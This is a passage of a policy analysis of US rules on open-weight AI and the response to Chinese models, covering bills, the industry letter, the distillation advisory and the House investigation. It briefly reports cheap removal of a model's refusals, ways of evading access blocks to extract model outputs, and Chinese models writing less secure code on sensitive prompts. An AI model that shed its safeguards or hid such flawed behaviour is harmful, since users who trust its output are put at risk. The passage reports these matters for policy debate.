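Businesses that modify an open model will rarely have duties of their own. A company counts as a frontier developer in California only if it uses more than 10^26 computing operations itself, and a clinic that fine-tunes a model uses a tiny fraction of that.

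The laws now in place rely mainly on disclosure, but earlier proposals posed a greater threat to open release. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from some derivatives. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Either rule could have led a cautious lawyer to advise against publishing a powerful model's weights, since the developer can't control how others later change the model.

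The computing threshold may also miss most American open-weight models. Engineers estimate the operations in ordinary training as six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. Ergo has 55 billion active weights, so it would reach 10^26 after about 300 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 303 trillion

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. For Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, the figure is almost 400 trillion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can add a lot of computing, so either model might still be covered. But a mixture-of-experts model takes much less computing to train than its total size suggests, and some highly capable models could stay below the threshold. A threshold based on tested abilities would track danger more closely, though it would be harder to apply before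 training ends.

The state laws could also be overturned. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to protect AI companies from differing state rules. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Open-weight developers would benefit most from the second protection, because they are least able to stop such use.

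### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would change more for open releases than any other federal bill. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. It could stop the fines for a closed model by withdrawing access, but not for an open model, because it could not recall weights that others had already downloaded.

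The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue developers over harm from defective AI systems. A business that substantially modified a system could become liable as its developer. This would protect the original developer in some cases but might discourage small companies from fine-tuning open models. Courts would also have to decide whether an open model is defective because its safeguards can be removed. If they ruled that it is, the Act could restrict releases more than a testing requirement would.

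A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access to export-controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power when it wrote to Anthropic. The bill would matter more to closed developers than to open-weight ones, since people who download weights don't need remote access to the developer's servers.

None of these bills is law, and neither is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which is part of the debate over Chinese models. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group argued that open weights benefit businesses in many industries, partly by lowering the cost of AI.

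## How should Washington respond to Chinese open-weight models?

The US government can pressure an American company before it publishes a model. It has little power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and once they put weights online, people in the United States can download them. Washington can still regulate what Americans do with their copies. No federal law prohibits ordinary companies from running Chinese models, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot. Officials considered several ways to change that in 2025 and 2026 but had adopted none by mid-November 2026.

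### Why American companies use Chinese models

Price is a major consideration in how Washington should respond. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In January 2026 both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, but a million tokens cost $1.20 with Kimi and $4.81 with GPT-5.2. A company that used a billion tokens a month would have paid $1,200 for Kimi or $4,810 for GPT-5.2.

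Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software and partly to state subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, for example, have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. But an American company that runs the weights on American chips doesn't get this cheap power, so it gains from Chinese subsidies mainly by not having to pay for the training.

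Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen. House Republicans cited that remark when they began investigating Airbnb six months later, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

The extent of this reliance is unclear. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). House investigators found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading website for open models. Neither figure measures dependence, because a start-up can build one minor feature on Qwen and run everything else on Claude, and downloads come from all over the world and are often automatic.

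Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026, came close to the best American models and was free to download. Until then, officials could think of Chinese models as cheap substitutes for somewhat older American ones. Officials worried that K3 could result in a crippling cyberattack and that the United States was losing its lead. K3 also threatened sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public.

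### The restrictions that officials dropped

The administration had already discussed restricting Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four plans, based on anonymous sources:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director considered an advisory about Chinese AI laboratories, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
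- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation killed all four.

The case of Z.ai suggests that the Entity List would not have cut off American access, although a source told Axios that it effectively would have. Luong notes that Commerce put Z.ai on the list in January 2025. Americans, including Hugging Face's staff, kept using its GLM models anyway. The list controls what Americans may send to a company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading what the company has published. Cautious lawyers might still advise against using a listed company's models.

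The liability order would have had more effect. Nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models. The supply-chain rules could have had the most effect, depending on what Commerce wrote into them.

Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions. By then some of the officials who had resisted them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Commerce Secretary and the White House chief of staff spent weeks debating whether to intervene. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director,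 publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would persuade the White House and lock in their lead, so they organised against the restrictions. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

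Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power. Diplomacy probably mattered too. Industry officials expected no harsh measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, and none came in the two months after it either. When the administration returned to the subject in November, it was looking for a response that would anger neither industry nor Beijing.

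### The industry letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published his first post on X to share an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft, Meta and the search company Perplexity were among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, but the longer list that Microsoft published has more than 250 names, including Amazon, SpaceX and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

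The companies compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that businesses could save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everyday work. Customers would also avoid being locked into one supplier, they said, and competition would spread the benefits of AI more widely. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

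The letter never mentions China, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese models. Someone could accept everything in it and still want to keep Qwen out of the software that runs a power grid. Most of the benefits that the companies listed would remain under a ban on Chinese models if American open models were just as good and cheap, but in July they were not.

Some signatories were franker in interviews. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which Replit would welcome as a buyer of AI. DoorDash, which also signed, was using Chinese models. OpenAI had less obvious reasons to defend its competitors. Forlini suggests that it feared the government would start deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had already been required to work closely with officials before it released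 GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He described two threats that worried him more than American companies' use of Chinese models. The main one was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The other was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would behave dangerously on their own.

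Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help with either threat. The Chinese army could use a model that its developer never published, and criminals would ignore the ban. He proposed three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, with stronger action against smuggling;
- deterring industrial-scale distillation of American models;
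- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful distillation. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

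The post also answered David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House. Days before the letter appeared, Sacks had written that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. The accusation was more damaging because Anthropic had not signed the letter. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

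Amodei's denial is explicit and on the record, while the claim about repeated lobbying comes from one unnamed person and may not refer to Anthropic. The denial is also consistent with the Times report, since a company can seek sanctions over distillation without wanting to ban open weights. Sacks has a point about Anthropic's interests, because a crackdown on distillation would protect Claude from imitators. But Nvidia, which led the other side, also has an interest, since it would lose sales under Amodei's first proposal.

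Some evidence suggests that chip controls have an effect. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computing to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Mandatory testing would be much harder to apply to Chinese models. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate because preventing biological weapons is in its own interest. Without that cooperation, an American testing law would delay American models but not Chinese ones.

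Amodei says little about the risks to companies that use Chinese models, such as hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier. Those risks were the main concern of the House investigation.

### How much does distillation explain?

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

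The American companies restrict access from China, so the Chinese developers went through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which disguise where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a company blocked one route, software switched to another. The developers checked the quality of the answers in case the company had deliberately made them worse.

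The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The House chairmen similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Luong, writing six months before the advisory, gives Chinese laboratories more credit, noting that DeepSeek popularised very large mixture-of-experts designs among open models and that a shortage of chips led Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods, which others have since adopted. Amodei, whose view falls between these, thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier but cannot take it past the United States.

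Even 100 billion tokens extracted from American models would be less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max. But a small amount of text can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and the agencies say DeepSeek specifically targeted reasoning. Distillation could therefore explain much of a Chinese model's skill at hard problems, but less of its general knowledge or low running cost. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled text, which only the Chinese developers could do.

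If the agencies are right, blocking distillation should make Chinese models fall further behind. If Luong's account is more accurate, Chinese models would still be good enough for most of the work that American companies give them. Either way, blocking distillation now would affect only future models, and sanctions on Moonshot would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Action against distillation is still worthwhile because it protects American developers' investment, and both Anthropic and its critics in the industry accept that some action is justified.

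### The House investigation

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published their report on 20 November after seven months of work. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics.

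The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of them had broken the law, but it covers only roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees had already conceded that Chinese models can offer lower costs and more customisation.

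Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That is hard to reconcile with Chesky's remark a year earlier, unless Airbnb has since changed its mix of models.

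DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, but that count doesn't by itself show heavy reliance. It includes any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total cost could have been as low as $125,000. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash could take up to six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

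Anysphere is the most worrying of the three cases. It built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere's customers thought they were buying an American product. According to Cotton, they include large defence contractors, which use Cursor to write software for the Department of War.

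The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The remaining risk is that the model itself behaves badly. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company can test for known problems, but it can't try every prompt. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. The tenders are weaker evidence of a danger to American companies, because the Chinese army's use of a related model doesn't give it access to Airbnb's servers.

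The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose cheap telecommunications equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison works well for products like Composer 2, since a model can pass through several products under different names and be harder to trace than a radio on a tower. It works less well for cost, because replacing a model doesn't require replacing hardware, and DoorDash expected most of its replacements to be quick. A downloaded model also keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions.

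Those terms are already changing. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, American companies could keep their old copies, but these would soon fall behind. The harm would depend on whether the companies could find a good replacement.

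The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar federal agencies and their contractors, with few exceptions, from using Chinese models for government work, and keep the models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They separately asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

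Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predicts that companies will ignore security to save money (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). His prediction is too harsh on Airbnb, which kept its models and data on American servers, but a fair warning about buyers who never ask what is inside a product.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

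Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) is a milder proposal. It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and to develop policies that help those models compete. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, and risks to personal data, supply chains and national security. It would publish the results and compare the foreign models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption.

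A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill then went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law.

As Evans describes it, the bill would not ban Chinese models or set aside money for American ones, but its public comparisons could still be useful. A small company can't do its own security research on Qwen, and it would learn more from a published test than from knowing that the model is Chinese. The bill's definition of an American model might be hard to apply, however. It covers models that Americans develop and excludes those developed by covered nations or companies those nations control. Commerce would have to decide whether the definition covers a model like Composer 2, which an American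 company developed from Chinese weights.

### Four options compared

Limits on federal procurement offer the most security for their cost, and a general ban offers the least.

| Option | Can the government enforce it? | Cost to American firms | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Against large hosts, but hardly against private copies | High | Fewer hidden flaws in business software, little effect on criminals |
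| Limits on federal procurement | Yes, if suppliers know what is in their products | Moderate, mostly for contractors | Protects sensitive government systems |
| Disclosure of a model's origin | Partly | Low to moderate | Helps buyers find and fix problems |
| Funding for American models | Needs little enforcement | None, apart from taxes | Less dependence, no effect on existing misuse |

A ban would be easy to enforce against Amazon or Microsoft, which could stop hosting Qwen within days, but much harder to enforce against a company that runs a renamed derivative on its own machines. Criminals would not comply. According to the House report, someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, and a ban on business use would not prevent that.

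The burden of a ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall on law-abiding companies. In July, a ban would have forced many of them onto much more expensive closed models and prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. A ban would do less harm now that Amazon's Ergo rivals Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. But if American models are that competitive, many customers will switch to them without a ban.

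Procurement limits are easier to enforce because the government is the customer and can write conditions into contracts, inspect suppliers and refuse to pay. The Department of War already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton wants to extend this ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government, which could go too far if it covered everything a contractor does. A company that sells furniture to the Navy poses no obvious threat if it uses Qwen to sort customers' emails. The House proposal is better targeted because it covers contract work, where a flawed model could affect government code or data.

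Such a limit also depends on contractors knowing which models they use. A contractor could have banned Kimi from its offices and still used it through Cursor. The government would therefore need something like the AI bill of materials to enforce a procurement rule properly.

Reuters reported in November that administration officials were considering a different kind of disclosure, which would make companies such as Airbnb announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would cost little, but it is mainly a way to embarrass companies. An Airbnb guest who reads that the assistant runs on Qwen would not learn where the servers are or whether anyone has tested the model. A bill of materials is more useful because it goes to people who can act on it. If researchers discovered that a version of Qwen writes insecure code, an electricity company could check which of its products contain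 that version.

Both kinds of disclosure rely largely on honesty, although Anysphere's experience shows that outsiders can sometimes identify a hidden base model. The paperwork could burden a company that changes models every month. A rule limited to critical infrastructure and software sold to other businesses would exempt most small users and still cover the cases where a model's hidden origin matters most.

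Funding American models would reduce dependence on Chinese ones without forbidding anything, but federal money for another giant model would probably add little because companies are already spending billions. The chairmen complained in their report that no American developer matched the price, performance and flexibility of Chinese models. But Amazon released Ergo 11 days later, and Meta and Reflection had published large models in October.

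Federal money would be better spent on small models. Researchers and small businesses depend on them, Qwen is the dominant family, and they are cheap to train. Renting the chips to train gpt-oss-20b, for example, would have cost less than $500,000. A modest programme could pay to develop and update a family of small American models, including base models, which OpenAI did not release for gpt-oss. It could build on the federal grant to Ai2.

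American weights are no harder to misuse than Chinese ones, so a funding programme would need its own safety tests. Small models well behind what people can already download should pass those tests fairly easily. If the government paid for an open model that could compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, it would have to decide how much risk of misuse it was willing to accept from its own release.
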